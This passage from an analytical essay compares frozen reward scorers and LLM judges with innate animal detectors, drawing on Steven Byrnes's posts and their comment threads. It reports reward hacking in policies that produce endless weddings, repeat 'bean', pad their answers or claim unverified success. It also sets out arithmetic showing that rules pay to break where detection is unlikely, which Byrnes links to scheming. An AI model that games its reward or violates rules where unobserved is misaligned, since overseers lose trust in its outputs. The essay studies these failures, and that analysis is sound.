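An innate detector may not have to work for long, though. Byrnes suggests that the drives to explore and to attend to human faces and speech may matter mainly at the start. Once a learner knows that new information is useful, it can seek information for that reason, without an innate reward for curiosity. The babies' fading preference for schematic faces is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it, because researchers measured attention, not reward.

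A frozen scorer usually supplies the reward throughout training. In the OpenAI experiments on over-optimization, true quality rose before it fell, so a crude scorer can be useful early in training even if it is a poor reward for the whole run.

Overall, a toxicity classifier is closer to an innate detector than a language-model judge is. It has a narrower purpose, responds to a simpler cue, and can't be redirected by editing a prompt. But both scorers face more optimization than most innate detectors do.

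### Is the wedding party a supernormal stimulus?

The OpenAI policy that turned every story into a wedding party suggests that frozen judges, like innate detectors, can respond most strongly to something other than what they are supposed to detect. Weddings apparently got a higher sentiment score than other happy events, much as the striped rod got more pecks than a gull's head.

But nobody has published the scores that would show whether the wedding was supernormal for that classifier. A supernormal stimulus has to draw a stronger response than the natural object, which for a sentiment classifier would be a story that readers find very positive. Researchers could have both the classifier and readers rate ordinary happy stories, wedding scenes, and wedding scenes with more and more cheerful details. The weddings would be supernormal if the classifier scored them above stories that readers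 found happier. If readers also found the weddings happiest, the classifier would have been right about their sentiment.

Tinbergen and Perdeck designed the rod, and the chicks pecked at it without any training. The policy instead found weddings by itself during training and then kept repeating them.

An animal's rewards often limit such repetition. For example, eating makes further food less rewarding. Suppose a wedding ending earned $1 - f$, where $f$ is the share of recent stories that ended in weddings, and every other happy ending earned 0.8. Weddings would earn more reward only until they made up 20% of the endings. With a frozen scorer, weddings would earn 1 every time, and a policy trained on reward alone would tend towards writing nothing else. The wedding case resembles a supernormal stimulus in that the scorer is probably biased, but the repetition has more to do with a reward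 that doesn't fall as weddings become more common.

The closer parallel may be a person who discovers a supernormal stimulus and then seeks it out. Sweets sweeter than any fruit are a plausible example. People design them, learn where to find them and come back for more, so the learner helps search for what triggers the detector.

### The dispute over strong optimization

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, people disagree about whether a learned scorer can do the job of an innate one. In section 2.4, Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI would bring back an old worry that a system will pursue exactly what its reward function specifies, whatever its designers meant. He then has an imaginary critic suggest an obvious solution: train a classifier on examples of good and bad behavior and use its score as the reward.

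Byrnes replies that this works for language models only because the optimization is mild. He describes training on human feedback as "a gentle thumb on the scale", often with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A brain-like system would have no such starting point, because its reward has to build all of its behavior. It would learn almost nothing from mild optimization, and under strong optimization it would find unusual cases in which the classifier is wrong.

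The critic objects that language models trained too hard against a classifier just repeat a word such as "bean", which makes them less capable and therefore harmless. Byrnes answers that this happens because current reinforcement learning is weak, and that a system able to make long plans and carry them out on the first try would pursue the same faulty reward competently.

The experiments in the earlier sections support the first part of this argument, that strong optimization against frozen scorers often finds their errors. They also suggest that the choice between useful text and "bean bean bean" is too simple, because policies that learned to pad their answers or praise their own work earned more reward without becoming incoherent. But none of them involved a system that made long-term plans to obtain reward, so Byrnes's conclusion about brain-like AGI remains theoretical.

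Byrnes prefers a reward function written in readable code. One commenter doubts that this would avoid the problem, since 500 lines of Python can have unintended best solutions just as a neural network can. Byrnes argues that the code doesn't have to spell out human values, because people develop most of the complexity of their values through learning and thought. That would explain why the code needn't be impossibly long, but short code can still contain errors. A painted stick is enough to trick the gull chick's simple detector, so if simple innate detectors work well, it must be for some reason other than accuracy.

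Another commenter asks about judges that follow written instructions, since a language model is unlikely to take them too literally, as a program would. Byrnes thinks his objection to trained classifiers applies equally to judges. The commenter then points out that the brainstem guides a much larger and more capable learning system, and asks why that system doesn't learn to trick it, or whether it does.

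Byrnes warns against treating the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals. If we do treat them that way, he says, the steering subsystem "wants" people to eat more in certain conditions, and people subvert this by taking Ozempic to reduce their appetite. Caffeine and melatonin are further examples. The commenter finds these examples unconvincing because they depend on technology that many people developed together, and asks what tricks a single brain could learn by itself.

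The commenter's next example is the brain's visual detector for spiders, which surely makes mistakes too. A toy spider on a string could set it off. But real spiders rarely try to look like something else, and the learning subsystem seldom optimizes hard to exploit the detector's flaws. The commenter suggests that a language model could also be part of a steering subsystem if its role, like the spider detector's, seldom exposed it to strong optimization.

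This proposal is useful, and Byrnes makes a similar point in a footnote to his post. He says that trained classifiers probably play a minor part in human social instincts, for example by recognizing human voices, and that they don't have to be perfect. The disagreement is therefore more about what the learner can gain from a classifier's errors than about whether an imperfect classifier can be useful.

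The spider detector is a favorable case because it delivers a penalty. If a toy sets it off, the person moves away and doesn't learn to repeat the mistake. If it misses a real spider, the person gains nothing and has no other reason to look for spiders that it misses. A judge usually delivers a reward, so the policy learns to seek out the judge's errors.

A toxicity classifier is more like the spider detector, since it penalizes what it detects. Its false alarms make the policy avoid harmless subjects, which is a real drawback, but they don't fill the output with strange text. Its misses cause problems mainly when something else makes the policy more likely to produce hostile text, such as a provocative prompt or a tendency inherited from the original model.

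The same test applies to the commenter's proposal. Suppose a program rewards correct answers to mathematics problems, and a judge only penalizes rude ones. Rudeness doesn't help make an answer correct, so the policy gains little by finding rude phrases that the judge misses. But if the reward is for sales and the judge penalizes lies, the policy gains whenever a lie helps to sell and the judge misses it. Using the judge less often would not remove this incentive. Nobody in the discussion reports an experiment on such a system, and most experiments with judges make the verdict the main reward instead.

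Innate detectors are also subject to strong searches for their errors, usually through the evolution of other species. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and Kilner, Noble and Davies found in 1999 that a cuckoo chick's rapid begging calls resemble those of a whole brood of the host's chicks. The host then brings the single cuckoo about as much food as a brood would get. This trick evolved over many generations. A policy in training can search for a judge's errors much faster because it produces thousands of texts in a short time, and each score directly changes what it writes next.

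Another commenter is more optimistic about learned rewards, arguing that evaluating something is often easier than producing it and that spam filters and safeguards against misuse work fairly well. Byrnes replies that these successes come from the debugging loop, in which developers see failures and correct them. Spam filters are a poor argument for frozen scorers, because their owners keep updating them as spammers change their methods. The commenter also acknowledges that language models have so far learned to solve hard problems mainly with rule-based rewards. The later rubric experiments offer some evidence for learned judges too.

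### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's deeper objection, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), is to rewards that depend only on a system's visible actions and their effects on the world. He calls these rewards "behaviorist" and argues that they can't distinguish a system that follows a rule from one that breaks it only when nobody will notice. A reward model's score for a finished text is behaviorist, and so is a judge's verdict.

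A small example shows why this matters. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra point, and getting caught costs 10. If the system gets caught half the time and can't tell the situations apart, breaking the rule costs it 4 points on average:

$$1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -4$$

It should then learn to follow the rule. But if it can recognize situations in which the chance of getting caught is only 2%, breaking the rule there earns 0.8 points on average:

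$$1 - 0.02 \times 10 = 0.8$$

The best strategy is then to follow the rule only where detection is likely. For example, if the rule forbids invented facts, a policy that writes answers could safely invent them where the judge can't check them.

Byrnes expects this to produce scheming in sufficiently capable systems, where they pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. The arithmetic supports only a weaker conclusion, that the reward favors hidden violations if the system can find them. A policy can learn this pattern without any plan or wish to deceive. Some of the evidence from judges fits the weaker conclusion, since policies learned to claim success where the judge failed to check for it.

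According to Byrnes, the brain partly avoids the problem because some of its rewards respond to thoughts. *Reward Function Design* (2025) again uses the example of a spider. The genome can build a detector for the sight of a spider, but not for the belief that one is somewhere in the room. If the penalty depended only on seeing the spider, a person could end it by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn that unseen spiders are nothing to worry about.

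He proposes that a learned predictor extends the detector's range. Seeing a spider and believing that one is nearby involve many of the same concepts, so the predictor can also respond to the belief and help trigger a real penalty. The learner can then no longer escape the penalty just by looking away. Frozen text scorers have no such predictor. An insult beyond the Perspective API's character limit did not affect the score, just as a spider does not affect a purely visual detector when the eyes are closed.

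Byrnes explains social motives in a similar way. A person may feel rewarded on realizing that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, even though nothing around them has changed. He suggests that people also get small rewards, perhaps thousands of times a day, from imagining how their friends would react to what they are doing, and that this is part of pride. Such a reward could encourage honesty even when nobody is watching, but it would depend on whose approval a person imagines. Byrnes notes that the same mechanism could make someone enjoy mocking a stranger's clothes.

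These are hypotheses about the brain, and Byrnes says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that they need much more work, especially experiments and data on the brain's wiring. He also acknowledges in the post on behaviorist rewards that he had not explained in detail how his pessimistic argument fails for rewards that use internal states. Giving the reward access to the learner's internals is not enough by itself. Curiosity rewards in existing AI systems already depend on what the learner can predict, and Byrnes thinks they make it harder to align a system with its designers' wishes.

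The KL penalty also uses information from inside the policy, its token probabilities, but these don't distinguish an unusual sentence that expresses a genuine new idea from one that exploits the reward. Byrnes makes the related objection that penalties for unfamiliar behavior would block the new ideas a capable system is supposed to have.

A frozen judge that reads a policy's internal activations could become unreliable as training changes them, because a pattern that once accompanied a false statement might later mean something else. The policy could also gain reward by changing the pattern while still making false statements. In Byrnes's account of the spider, a fixed detector supplies the original signal, but a learned part of the brain extends it to beliefs. If that part has to keep learning as the brain's concepts change, a completely frozen scorer can't have the feature of the brain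 that he most wants to copy.
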